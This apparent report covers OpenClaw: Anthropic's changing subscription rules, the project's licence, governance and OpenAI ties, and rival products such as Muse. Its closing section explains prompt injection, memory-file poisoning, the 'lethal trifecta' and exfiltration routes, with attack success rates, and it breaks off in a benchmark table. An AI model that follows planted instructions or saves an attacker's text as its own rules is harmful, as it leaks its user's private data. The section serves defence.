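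On April 3, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, announced that Claude subscriptions would stop covering OpenClaw the next day. Anthropic told customers in an email, preserved in Hacker News' *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, that the rule applied to all third-party harnesses and that enforcement would begin with OpenClaw. Users could still pay through the API or turn on "extra usage", which is metered billing on top of a plan. Anthropic offered a one-time credit and discounts of up to 30% on usage bought in advance.

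The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reported that some users faced costs up to 50 times higher. For someone on the $20 plan, that would be $1,000 a month. At Opus 4.6's price of $5 per million, this would buy 200 million uncached input tokens, the amount that nine of the idle agents above would read. A 50-fold increase is believable for the heaviest users but not for typical ones.

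The ban soon weakened. By April 21, OpenClaw's documentation stated that Anthropic's staff had told the project that "OpenClaw-style Claude CLI usage is allowed again", in a passage KOCPC quoted. The Claude CLI is the command-line version of Claude Code. That day on Hacker News (2026), one user wrote that Anthropic seemed to have stopped detecting OpenClaw's system prompt by keyword, but another was still getting a message that third-party apps drew on extra usage.

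In mid-May Anthropic announced that, from June 15, subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for programmatic use. The credit would be worth $20 on Pro, $100 on Max 5x and $200 on Max 20x, according to the code editor company Zed. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* reported that usage would be charged at API prices and unused credit would expire. The change was a cut for anyone who had been running agents through Claude Code on a plan's ordinary limits, though some headlines described it as Anthropic letting OpenClaw back in. Zed called it "a major cost increase" for heavy users.

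The arrangement never took effect. On June 15 Anthropic paused it, leaving programmatic use on the ordinary plan limits.

On October 7 Anthropic introduced a different credit, which adds to the plan's limits instead of replacing part of them. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* sets it at $100 a month for Max 5x, $200 for Max 20x, and up to $500 shared among the members of a Team plan. Free, Pro and Enterprise customers do not get it. The credit pays for API use but not interactive work in Claude Code, and it expires at the end of each billing cycle. An idle OpenClaw agent on Opus 5.5 with the default cache setting would use up a Max 5x credit in about 28 days. With the one-hour cache, it would use less than a twentieth of the credit on input.

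### What a Claude subscriber may do with OpenClaw now

Press reports from different months give opposite answers, and most were correct when they appeared. Anthropic's own pages, read together with OpenClaw's, support the following:

| How OpenClaw reaches Claude | What pays | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| **With an API key** | October credit, then metered billing | Allowed |
| **Through Claude Code, with the user signed in there** | The plan's ordinary limits | Allowed for ordinary, individual use |
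| **Directly, with a saved subscription pass** | Probably extra usage | Probably not allowed |

The API key is the simplest case. 凤凰网's *Claude突然白送500刀* (2026) reported that the October credit works in any third-party tool that accepts a Claude key, which fits Anthropic's description.

In the second arrangement, the user installs Claude Code, signs in and chooses "Claude CLI" when setting up OpenClaw. OpenClaw then runs each turn through Claude Code and never reads or forwards the login, according to OpenClaw's *Anthropic*. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* confirms that this programmatic use still counts against the subscription's limits. Anthropic's legal terms for Claude Code bar outside developers from routing requests through users' plan credentials, but they do not prevent a person from signing in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code with their own subscription.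 A Pro subscriber can therefore run OpenClaw today at no extra charge until they reach the plan's limits.

The scope of this permission is unclear. The advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage", but Anthropic doesn't define when a personal agent that runs through the night stops being ordinary use. It also reserves the right to enforce its rules without notice. OpenClaw recommends an API key for shared automation and for anyone who needs predictable costs.

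The third arrangement may violate Anthropic's terms. OpenClaw lets users paste in a long-lived subscription pass and can send requests with it directly to Anthropic, labelled with a Claude Code version number. The terms forbid developers to "collect, store, or intermediate" such passes. OpenClaw could argue that the user stores the pass, since the software runs on the user's own machine, but the requests closely resemble the ones Anthropic blocked in January. The billing is also uncertain. In its June notice, Anthropic wrote that "third-party app usage" still drew on plan limits. Three weeks later, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) reported that signing in directly through the coding agent pi led to per-token charges. By "third-party app usage", Anthropic most likely meant apps that run on top of Claude Code.

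Anthropic's terms influence which harness an open-source agent uses, as well as what it costs to run. With an API key, OpenClaw can run its own loop around the model, but to use a subscription safely, it has to hand the loop to Claude Code. The type of access also affects what happens when a safety filter stops a request. With an API key, OpenClaw asks Anthropic to let another Claude model answer, but with a subscription login, the user gets an error.

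### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's first stated reason was load; the company said in an April email that third-party tools put "an outsized strain on our systems". Anthropic had already tightened its own customers' limits at busy hours, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), so the shortage was real and wasn't confined to OpenClaw users. But the email gave no figure for the share of the load that came from third-party tools. In June, Anthropic left programmatic use on plan limits after all, so either it had found more capacity or the strain had become manageable.

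Cherny also complained that outside tools often failed to use caching well. The arithmetic supports this, since a harness that breaks the cache can make a task more than four times as expensive, and OpenClaw's default check misses the cache every time. Claude Code manages caching for the user, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide. Poor caching is a reason to charge wasteful tools more, or to count uncached tokens more heavily against a plan's limits, but it doesn't justify excluding a harness that caches well. The April rule covered every third-party harness, however well it cached. OpenClaw's developers have since done a lot of work to keep the opening of each prompt identical between calls.

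The best of Anthropic's reasons is about pricing. "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools," Cherny wrote. People sleep, and most come nowhere near their limits. An agent on a timer can use its full allowance every week. In April, the idle agent in the example would have cost $54 a month in uncached input on Opus 4.6, even at the slower hourly interval that OpenClaw then used for Claude subscription logins. That is nearly three times the price of the cheapest plan. (API prices include a profit margin, so the computation cost Anthropic less than that.)

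This reason doesn't fit where Anthropic drew the line in April, though. A person typing into OpenCode uses the model much as a person typing into Claude Code does, and a script can run Claude Code all night. The May plan fit better, because it would also have moved Anthropic's own programmatic tools to the separate credit. But it would still have charged for work done by hand in Zed's editor as if it were automated.

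Critics believed the real aim was to favour Anthropic's products. David Heinemeier Hansson, creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the January block "a paranoid attempt to force devs into Claude Code". Steinberger, by then at OpenAI, said the timing of the April change was no coincidence, according to TechDefused's *Anthropic cuts off Claude Code subscribers from third-party AI agents*. Cherny partly conceded the point when he wrote that Anthropic was prioritising "our customers using our products and API". Subscribers could use the same model for much less through Claude Code than through a rival harness, which puts small projects that can't subsidise usage at a serious disadvantage.

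The critics are right about the effect on competition, but their claim that Anthropic meant to shut rivals out is harder to support. A company with that aim would probably not have kept selling rivals its models at the API prices everyone else pays, or let OpenClaw control Claude Code with a subscription. The October credit also covers outside tools but excludes interactive Claude Code. Anthropic seems to be acting more like a company that is short of computing power and saves its discount for its own product.

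### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI, by contrast, has let open frameworks use its subscriptions. Right after Anthropic's January block, OpenCode released a version that let people use ChatGPT Plus and Pro plans through Codex. OpenClaw can manage a user's OpenAI login itself, which Anthropic doesn't permit for its own accounts, and it supports similar subscriptions from the Chinese companies Qwen Cloud, MiniMax and Z.AI. When Anthropic announced its May credit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered new business customers two free months of Codex, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

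Google was stricter than Anthropic, at least at first, because users lost their accounts' AI features rather than getting a new bill. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* reports that in mid-February Google restricted the accounts of AI Ultra subscribers who had connected them to OpenClaw, without warning them first.

OpenAI's policy reduced the harm that Anthropic's did to OpenClaw users, since a subscriber who lost Claude in April could move to a ChatGPT plan the same day. But OpenAI faces the same costs as Anthropic, and generous terms are a cheap way to win customers from a rival that is short of capacity. Axios expects all the labs to move away from unlimited use eventually. An open framework that relies on OpenAI's flat price today is in much the same position as OpenClaw was when it relied on Anthropic's before April.

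### If every lab closed access

If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other makers of closed models stopped serving outside harnesses, even at full price, people could still download OpenClaw and every open-weight model published so far. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

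Three months makes little difference to most of what these agents do. Four months of progress in OpenAI's models added only 4 points on Terminal-Bench. But general benchmarks may understate the loss. They don't measure how well a model resists planted instructions, and a weaker model can do much worse in an unfamiliar harness, as Qwen3.8-27B did in Goose.

The gap might not stay at three months either. Users would keep getting better models if Chinese companies kept publishing their weights. If those companies also stopped, existing downloads would still work but would fall another month behind each month. Open developers can also learn from the outputs of closed models, so losing access to those models might slow them down.

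Running a top open-weight model is the harder problem for an individual. A model with a trillion parameters, about the size of the Kimi K2.5 used in *Agents of Chaos*, takes up roughly 500 gigabytes even when each parameter is compressed to four bits. Running it requires about eight data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per processor per hour, the server costs $14,400 for 30 days, as much as 133 of the idle Opus 5.5 agents on the default cache setting. Almost nobody would pay that for a personal assistant. Most people would instead buy access by the token from a company that runs the model for many customers, and would again depend on a supplier. But several companies can host the same open weights, so a user refused by one can switch to another and keep the same model.

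A smaller model can run at home. Qwen3.8-27B needs about 14 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, plus working memory for the context, so it fits on a good graphics card or a well-equipped Mac. In OpenCode it came within 6 points of GPT-5.6 Sol on Yao and colleagues' workplace tasks. Running a model at home isn't necessarily cheaper than paying for a hosted one. A computer that averages 60 watts uses about $7 of electricity a month at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, while Haiku 5.5 could read the idle agent's 21.6 million tokens for $2.70. At current prices, privacy and the certainty that no company can switch the model off are better reasons to run it at home.

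## How people, designs and money move between open projects and the labs

Besides selling models to open frameworks, labs hire the frameworks' developers, donate money, copy designs, and publish code and file formats that the frameworks use. In OpenClaw's first year, Anthropic objected to its name, OpenAI hired its founder and became a donor, and Meta released a rival that uses some of the same file names.

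### Four kinds of control

Control of an open-source project can mean any of four things. The licence sets out what anyone may do with the code. A trademark's owner can stop others from using a confusingly similar name for similar products. The people with merge rights decide which changes enter the official version, which users receive when they update. Whoever provides the money and staff influences how much work gets done, and often which work.

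| Kind of control | Who has it at OpenClaw |
|---|---|
| **Licence** | Everyone may use, change and sell the code |
| **Name** | The Foundation's announcement doesn't name an owner |
| **Merging** | Several dozen maintainers, with Peter Steinberger having the final say |
| **Money and staff** | The Foundation, its donors, and companies that assign employees to the project |

A company can have one kind of influence over a project without the others. Anthropic got the project to change its name but had no say over its code. OpenAI has no more right to the code than anyone else, even though it employs the lead developer.

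### What the MIT licence gives away

OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, the most popular open-source software licence according to Mitchell's *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016). The licence gives anyone free permission to use, copy, modify, publish, sublicense and sell the software (SPDX, *MIT License*). The only condition is that copies or "substantial portions" of the software include the copyright notice and the licence text. A company can therefore put all of OpenClaw inside a closed product without publishing its changes or paying anyone.

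This permission is effectively permanent for code that is already public. Unlike some licences, this one doesn't contain the word "irrevocable", but lawyers generally doubt that a copyright holder could withdraw the permission from people who follow the licence's terms. The Foundation could still close the source of a later version, such as OpenClaw 3.0, but version 2.0 would stay open.

Something similar happened to the database Redis. In March 2024 the company behind it moved new versions from a permissive licence to more restrictive ones. Within days, developers backed by Amazon, Google and others had copied the last open version to start a separate project, or fork, called Valkey.

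An OpenClaw fork could start with all the code but few of the users. The licence doesn't cover the name, the web address, the account that publishes updates or ClawHub, the project's site for sharing skills. Users who update OpenClaw get whatever the holder of that publishing account has released. OpenClaw had about 81,000 forks by August 26, 2026, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. But people usually create a fork on GitHub just to propose a change, so probably few of these are rival projects.

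Patent rights are less clear under the MIT licence, which never mentions them. *Why so little love for the patent grant in the MIT License?* disputes the common view that the licence therefore gives no patent permission, or only an implied one. The Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI uses for Codex, grants patent rights explicitly.

### Anthropic's complaint about the name

Steinberger's project began as "WhatsApp Relay" and became Clawd, a pun on Claude and a lobster's claw, in November 2025. When he announced the current name on the OpenClaw blog, Steinberger wrote that Anthropic's lawyers had "politely asked us to reconsider" and added, "Fair enough." The complaint was reasonable, because trademark law is largely about whether people will be confused about who makes a product. Clawd sounds almost exactly like Claude, and the project recommended using it with Anthropic's models.

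Anthropic's *Trademark guidelines* allow others to use its names only in ways it specifically permits, and Anthropic can end that permission at any time. Even so, the law generally allows a project to state truthfully that it works with Claude.

The next name, Moltbot, came out of a Discord discussion at five in the morning and didn't last long. Before switching to OpenClaw, Steinberger searched for conflicting trademarks, bought web addresses and wrote code to move existing installations to the new name. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* that people linked to cryptocurrency briefly hijacked Steinberger's accounts while he was changing them. Steinberger told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he was close to crying and nearly deleted the project. Even a polite request to change a name can be hard on a developer with no legal or security staff.

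The dispute didn't affect anyone's right to use the code. Other projects also explicitly separate rights to their code from rights to their branding. ZeroClaw Labs, which makes a similar agent, has licences for its code and a separate policy for its name. Brand instructions for OpenClaw, listed in skills.sh's *OpenClaw Brand*, refer users to a separate file on rights before they copy its logo or other artwork.

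### Who decides what goes into OpenClaw

An April 2026 copy of OpenClaw's rules for contributors gives Steinberger's title as "Benevolent Dictator", an old half-joking term in open-source software for a founder who has the final say. Anyone can submit changes, but only maintainers can merge them. Under the rules, prospective maintainers apply by email with links to their earlier work, and the project adds them "slowly and deliberately". According to OpenClaw's *Onboarding and Skills for Maintainers*, a file named VISION.md sets out priorities and lists what not to merge.

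A maintainer report from OpenClaw (2026) for May 25 lists 45 people with access and describes 23 of them individually. Of those 23, four are listed under the Foundation, three work for Microsoft, two each for OpenAI, Atlassian and Tencent, and one for Red Hat. The other nine are independent or work elsewhere. Only Steinberger is labeled "admin". The report lists him under the Foundation, although he had already joined OpenAI. He accounted for 240 of the 373 code changes and 148 of the 242 new proposals counted that day. These counts suggest that he still had an active role in the project, though they may overstate his share of the decisions because they cover a single day and he writes code with AI agents.

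OpenAI's software also helps review changes. Under the April rules, contributors with access to Codex must run its review on their code first, treat it as "the current highest standard of AI review", and address every relevant comment. The code Codex checks therefore includes code that connects OpenClaw to rival labs' models. This gives OpenAI little direct power, because Codex can only comment and a human maintainer makes the decision. One maintainer interviewed by GitHub prefers Microsoft's equivalent, GitHub Copilot.

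### Steinberger's move to OpenAI

On February 15, 2026, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. He had been losing up to $10,000 a month on the project, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had contacted him personally, according to Roytburg. In his announcement, Steinberger wrote that OpenClaw could have become a huge company but that running one didn't interest him. He wanted access to the newest models and research so he could build an agent "even my mum can use". He promised to move OpenClaw to a foundation and disclosed that OpenAI already sponsored the project.

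Shortly before the announcement, Lessin, Drew and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI in Advanced Talks to Hire OpenClaw Founder* that OpenAI was also discussing jobs with a handful of other people who helped maintain the project. The May report shows two OpenAI employees with access, Kevin Lin and Nik Pash, but does not show whether OpenAI hired them from the project or assigned them to it. Pash is responsible for the connection to Codex.

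OpenAI hired Steinberger for his skill and ideas, and probably also gained goodwill among his users. It didn't buy OpenClaw, since it could already use the code for free. Critics accused Steinberger of selling out a project that had stood for keeping people's data away from large companies. He replied on X that OpenAI had hired him, not OpenClaw. He is right about who owns the code, but he kept the final say over OpenClaw when he changed jobs, so an OpenAI employee now has that power.

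### The Foundation and its donors

Volunteers still managed the project for some months after the move, according to Osawa and Drew's *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*. In March the investor Dave Morin, who is on the Foundation's board, discussed the plans on the podcast This Week in Startups. The notes for the episode, *How the OpenClaw foundation bullet-proofed its future* (2026), say that Steinberger "retains directional control".

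The Foundation launched in July as a 501(c)(3), a US tax-exempt charity with no shareholders. Its OpenClaw announcement lists ten employees, six in engineering and four in operations, and four major donors: the University of Michigan (the largest), OpenAI, Offline Holdings and Lobster Computer Company. Morin also founded the investment firm Offline Ventures, so Offline Holdings is probably connected to him.

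The announcement doesn't list amounts, so readers can't tell from it how much the project depends on each donor. OpenAI also helps in ways that may not count as donations. It supports the project's use of AI models, which could be expensive for developers who work through agents all day. It also provided a security tool and pays Steinberger, who leads Claw Labs, a team inside OpenAI that works on what the announcement calls "shared product improvements". Among other companies, Tencent has full-time maintainers on the project, and Red Hat has a dedicated team led by the maintainer Sally O'Malley.

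OpenClaw's introductory page on GitHub now describes the software as "developed in the open by the OpenClaw Foundation". According to the July announcement, though, "Peter [Steinberger] keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones", while the Foundation provides governance, funding and paid staff. The Foundation reportedly has a charter and a technical steering committee, but the announcement describes neither. It also doesn't list the directors or explain who chooses them, whether donors get seats, or what happens when a decision affects Steinberger's employer.

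These rules differ widely between foundations. *How many open source board seats can sponsorship buy?* (Robertson, 2026) compares nine organisations, not including OpenClaw's. At the PHP Foundation, which supports a programming language, sponsors can hold up to seven of ten board seats and now hold six. A two-thirds vote takes seven members, so one more seat would let the sponsors pass such a measure alone. The Drupal Association gives sponsors a logo but no seats. A donation to OpenClaw's Foundation could buy board seats, just a logo, or something in between.

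Red Hat's changing description of its role doesn't settle the question. Red Hat first announced that it was joining as a "founding member", then retitled the post. The September 9 version is Watt (2026), *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*. Foundations often give votes to members but not to sponsors, so the change may reflect the Foundation's rules, or it may just correct the wording.

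### Is OpenClaw independent of OpenAI?

The Foundation wants OpenClaw to be "the Switzerland of AI", a neutral platform that every lab's models can connect to.

The best of these arguments is that nobody can take OpenClaw's existing code away, which the MIT licence guarantees. Most users might still follow the official name and updates, even to a closed version. But a fork can succeed when large companies support it, as Valkey did, and engineers from Microsoft, Tencent, Atlassian and Red Hat already know OpenClaw's code. One reason Red Hat gave for supporting the Foundation was the fear that a single backer could change the licence.

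Supporters also point out that OpenAI can't buy a charity, because a charity has no shares. But charity status restricts how an organisation uses its money much more than who sits on its board. Robertson's comparison shows that sponsors can dominate the board of a non-profit foundation without owning anything.

Another premise is that support comes from too many places for one company to dominate. The Foundation works with more than 30 organisations, and OpenAI is not its largest donor. If OpenAI stopped donating, Michigan and the other donors might make up the difference. The model use and Steinberger's time would be harder to replace, and no other donor employs the person who makes the final decisions.

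OpenClaw then relies on Steinberger to act in its interest rather than OpenAI's. He has a strong reason to be fair, because he created the project and has his own reputation to protect. But suppose someone submits a tool that copies a person's settings and memories from OpenAI's Dots into OpenClaw. The tool would help OpenClaw's users and draw customers away from OpenAI. Steinberger has the final say, and he leads a team at OpenAI. Even if nobody there asked him to reject the tool, he would know what his employer preferred. Many organisations would have someone else decide, but the announcement mentions no such rule.

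OpenAI has committed to keeping OpenClaw open and independent, but the announcement doesn't give the terms, so outsiders can't tell how long the commitment lasts or whether anyone could enforce it. It still has some force because it is public, and OpenAI would be embarrassed to break it.

The evidence so far favours the supporters. OpenClaw still works with Claude and several Chinese companies' models, all of which compete with OpenAI's, even though OpenAI has had plenty of time to start using the project against its rivals.

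OpenClaw is therefore open in a way that OpenAI can't easily undo, and it is neutral in practice, but it isn't institutionally independent of OpenAI in its technical direction. Its technical direction depends on one person's judgement and on the goodwill of that person's employer.

Several events would provide better evidence. The maintainers might merge something that clearly costs OpenAI money, such as the tool for leaving Dots, or the Foundation might overrule Steinberger. If he left OpenAI or was given other work there, we would see whether his authority depends on his current job. He publicly criticised Anthropic when it restricted its subscriptions in April, so it would be telling if OpenAI did the same and he did not criticise it. The Foundation's annual tax return should also list its directors and state whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

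### Copied code, copied designs and similar products

Companies can benefit from an open project in three ways that people often confuse. They can put its code into their own products, which the MIT licence allows if they keep the copyright and licence notice. They can write new code that copies the project's design, such as how it arranges files or when it wakes the agent. This usually needs no licence, because copyright generally protects the code and text someone has written, not the ideas behind them. They can also make a similar product because customers want one, perhaps without copying anything.

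| Product | Company | Relation to OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| **NemoClaw** | Nvidia | Installs OpenClaw itself |
| **Scout** | Microsoft | Built with OpenClaw's technology |
| **Muse** | Meta | New code, with a closely copied design |
| **Dots** | OpenAI | Similar product from the company that employs OpenClaw's founder |

Nvidia's NemoClaw includes OpenClaw itself, so every NemoClaw user is also an OpenClaw user. Nvidia has an obvious interest in people running models on its hardware. Microsoft's Scout departs further from OpenClaw by giving each agent its own identity and adding controls for businesses. Microsoft also contributes code to OpenClaw, so it doesn't have to maintain a separate version alone. Steinberger told GitHub that companies more often end up "just maintaining a fork and not caring".

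Startups have done much the same. The Information described Genspark Claw, which runs each user's agent on a separate virtual computer in Microsoft's cloud. If the agent downloads malware, the damage should be limited to that virtual computer and not reach the user's laptop.

Meta's agent, Muse, is the most disputed case. Begeek's *Meta ne le cache plus* (2026) reports that Nat Friedman, who heads product at Meta's AI lab, tried OpenClaw in January and bought hundreds of Mac Minis so his team could use it. Gizmodo's *Meta Reportedly Building OpenClaw-Like Agent Called ‘Hatch’* later relayed a report that Meta was building a consumer version because OpenClaw was "far too complicated for most non-technical users". Muse launched in September and reached the top of the US App Store. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* cites Zuckerberg as saying that more than 10 million people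 in the US and Canada had set up accounts by October 21.

Users soon noticed that Muse had a SOUL.md file with nearly the same text as OpenClaw's. One of them asked Muse and got the reply that its system files matched OpenClaw's. A model's account of its own origins is poor evidence, but Friedman then acknowledged that OpenClaw had strongly inspired Muse. He maintained that Meta had built the app from scratch. Asked about the file names and the text, he answered in effect that Steinberger had got it right.

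Both of Friedman's claims can be true, because the program and its text files are separate works. Meta could have written every line of Muse's program and still reused the words of SOUL.md. The MIT licence covers documentation as well as code, so Meta could copy those words, but it may have had to include OpenClaw's notice, depending on where the text came from and whether it amounts to a "substantial portion" of the software. Meta owes OpenClaw no money either way, and it wasn't among the donors and partners that the Foundation named in July.

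Meta did change some important things. Muse gives each user a permanent virtual computer in Meta's cloud instead of running on the user's own machine. It is also stricter than OpenClaw's default settings, because a separate system called Sentinel allows each action, blocks it or refers it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Users can let the agent read from a service without writing to it, or limit a permission to one transaction. Meta's executives know that people approve requests without thinking if they see too many, so Muse carries out lower-risk actions that the user has already authorised without asking again. Heer (2026), in *Muse Is What Meta Means by ‘Personal Superintelligence’*, thinks a virtual computer is overkill for buying tickets, especially if he still has to confirm the purchase by hand.

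Muse also has a different business model. It is free up to a high limit, and Zuckerberg expects to profit from "a small fee from transactions" (Reece, 2026, *Muse's mission*). Reece thinks this avoids some of the problems of advertising but makes privacy even more important. The fee also gives Meta a reason to prefer that the agent recommend buying something. In *How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?*, Battelle (2026) repeated his 2024 warning that agents for travel or insurance won't work if they are "beholden to the same business models" as today's large technology companies. OpenClaw users can at least choose a model whose maker earns nothing from the purchase.

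OpenAI already had many of the same parts. Reece points out that ChatGPT Work also gives each user a cloud computer with eight gigabytes, the same as Muse, though few people know about it. OpenAI then launched Dots in September. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts that the user connects. That makes Dots a similar product, but it doesn't show that OpenAI copied anything. If some of OpenClaw's ideas did reach Dots, Steinberger could have brought them from memory, and comparing code would not reveal them.

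### What open projects take from the labs

Ideas also move from the labs to open projects. The "soul" in OpenClaw's SOUL.md file comes from Anthropic. According to *SOUL.md*, a web page credited to Steinberger's agent Clawd, researchers found in December 2025 that Claude could partly reconstruct a document Anthropic had used to train its character. People called it the soul document. OpenClaw borrowed the name and turned the idea into a file that the user can edit, and Meta then adopted the file. Training on Anthropic's document changed the model's parameters, whereas SOUL.md is only text in the context, which the model can more easily ignore.

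Three widely used formats also came from labs. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the format for skills. OpenAI introduced AGENTS.md in August 2025 as a standard place for instructions to coding agents. OpenClaw uses all three, and its skills are compatible with the conventions of Claude Code and Cursor, according to UN University. Amplifying's *Muse Code* lists support for skills and MCP in Meta's closed coding agent.

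Shared formats make it easier to switch between open frameworks and lab products. Someone who has written skills for OpenClaw can use many of them in Claude Code, and vice versa, though skills that depend on one program's special tools will need changes. A lab benefits from a common format even when a rival uses it, because each new MCP connection makes agents more useful, including those running on the lab's models.

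Labs have also published complete harnesses. OpenClaw can run OpenAI's Codex as a complete harness, and the Apache licence lets other projects copy individual parts of it, including the code that compacts a long conversation, if they keep the notices and mark the files they change. Some of those parts use services on OpenAI's servers, which other projects can't copy.

In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation to look after some of this shared work. Anthropic gave it MCP, OpenAI gave it AGENTS.md, and the payments company Block gave it the coding agent goose. Its top-tier members at launch were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members pay dues, and a governing board decides on the budget, new members and new projects, but each project controls its own technical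 direction.

Each top-tier member of a Linux Foundation group usually gets a board seat. At OpenJS, another such group, every Platinum member appoints one director, with no limit on the number of these directors, according to Robertson. If the Agentic AI Foundation works the same way, small projects that depend on MCP have little say over the foundation's budget, while the labs have several votes. Decisions about the contents of MCP, however, stayed with its maintainers, including one of its creators at Anthropic.

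The labs still have influence over both foundations. The Agentic AI Foundation divides it among competitors, so Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can check one another. At OpenClaw's foundation, OpenAI is the only one of the three named as a donor, and it employs the person who makes the final technical decisions. OpenClaw's users have no formal vote in either foundation, though they can copy the code and develop it separately.

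## How open-source agents are attacked and how they can be protected

A stranger can attack an OpenClaw user by planting instructions in an email the agent will read, by exploiting a mistake in OpenClaw's code, or by publishing a skill that steals passwords. Developers can fix the code and remove malicious skills. But nobody has found a way to make a model reliably ignore instructions in text it should treat only as information, so the most dependable defences limit what an agent can do after an attack succeeds.

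### What counts as an attack

An attack here means that an outsider deliberately uses an agent, or the software around it, to harm the agent's user. An outsider is anyone the user hasn't authorised to direct the agent. This definition excludes accidents, where nobody intends harm, and misuse, where the user intends it.

MJ Rathbun's hostile blog post about Scott Shambaugh wasn't an attack in this sense, because no outsider caused it and the victim wasn't the agent's user. If a fraudster takes over Sam's agent and emails Sam's contacts asking for money, the fraudster is attacking Sam, whose account and reputation suffer, as well as defrauding the contacts. A programmer who carelessly leaves a flaw in a skill hasn't attacked anyone but has created a vulnerability, which is a weakness that someone else could use.

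### The trust boundary

The trust boundary separates the text an agent should obey from the rest of the text in its context. The agent should obey Sam's messages, the instructions in AGENTS.md and OpenClaw's system prompt. It may use facts from emails, web pages, calendar invitations and tool results, but it shouldn't follow any instructions they contain.

Suppose Priya writes, "Friday doesn't work, can we do Monday?" The agent should pass this on to Sam. If Sam has already told it to "sort out a time with Priya", it can move the call without asking him, because he has given Priya's email some authority over the time. That authority doesn't cover a request in the same email for a copy of another client's contract. Which requests the agent should follow depends on the task, so a fixed list of trusted senders isn't enough. Skills make the problem harder, because a stranger writes the instructions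 and the user chooses to have the agent follow them.

Models often mistake untrusted data for trusted instructions. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, explain that a harness joins the two into a single context, where the model has no reliable way to distinguish them. Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that a customer's name can't be run as a command, but a language model has only one channel. OpenClaw wraps outside content in markers that identify it as untrusted, but the markers are also text, and the model can give them too little weight. Training makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

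Planting text in this way is called prompt injection. It is direct if the attacker writes to the agent, and indirect if the attacker puts the text somewhere the agent will read it. The effect can outlast the conversation. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that write a false rule into an agent's long-term memory. An OpenClaw agent can edit MEMORY.md and AGENTS.md, so it can save an attacker's text there and treat it as one of its own instructions the next day.

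OpenClaw also applies the term to people. Its documentation assumes one trust boundary per Gateway, meaning that everyone who can direct the agent trusts everyone else. By default, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and don't process the message, according to OpenClaw's *Security*. People who share an agent also share its access. The UN University (UNU) points out that the default session mode in a shared installation can show one user's history, files and API keys to another. Shared sessions in version 2.0 let an owner decide who may read or take part, but Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that the developers don't regard these controls as a security boundary either.

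### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Planted instructions do the most damage when an agent has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information to the outside world. The security company Sophos notes that this combination is becoming known as the "lethal trifecta", a term Willison coined in 2025. An agent with all three that follows instructions planted in a stranger's text can send the private data to the attacker.

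Each part is harmless enough alone. An agent that reads strangers' web pages has nothing to leak if it holds no private data, and one that holds Sam's tax records won't read an attacker's text if it reads only Sam's messages. But an ordinary email account provides all three parts, because the mailbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the agent can send from it. Removing the ability to send email may not be enough, since an agent can also pass information to a website by requesting an address that contains it.

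The combination explains theft better than other kinds of harm. An attacker who wants to delete Sam's files only needs the agent to read untrusted text and have permission to delete. Li and colleagues take a wider view, arguing that untrusted content, independent action, extensions and privileged access can each be managed separately but become unstable when combined.

These same features make an agent worth having. The researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that more access makes such a system both more interesting and more dangerous. An agent that never read strangers' emails, for example, wouldn't be much use to Sam for arranging meetings with new clients.

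### How often planted instructions work

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a Gray Swan test of attacks of this kind. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded within a certain number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% |
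| **GPT-5.1** | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

On a first attempt, the best of these models was more than twice as resistant as the worst, so OpenClaw had a reason to recommend Opus partly for its resistance to injection. With 100 attempts, attackers usually succeeded against every model. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 38% in ten attempts and 99% in 100. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that the model consistently resisted some kinds of attack. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since then, and Anthropic chose to publish a comparison that its own models led. The increase in success with repeated attempts is a more lasting finding than the ranking, because an agent that reads a public email address around the clock gives attackers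 as many attempts as they want.

Defences in the harness also change the rate. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, put GPT-4o through simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with instructions planted in the tool results:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
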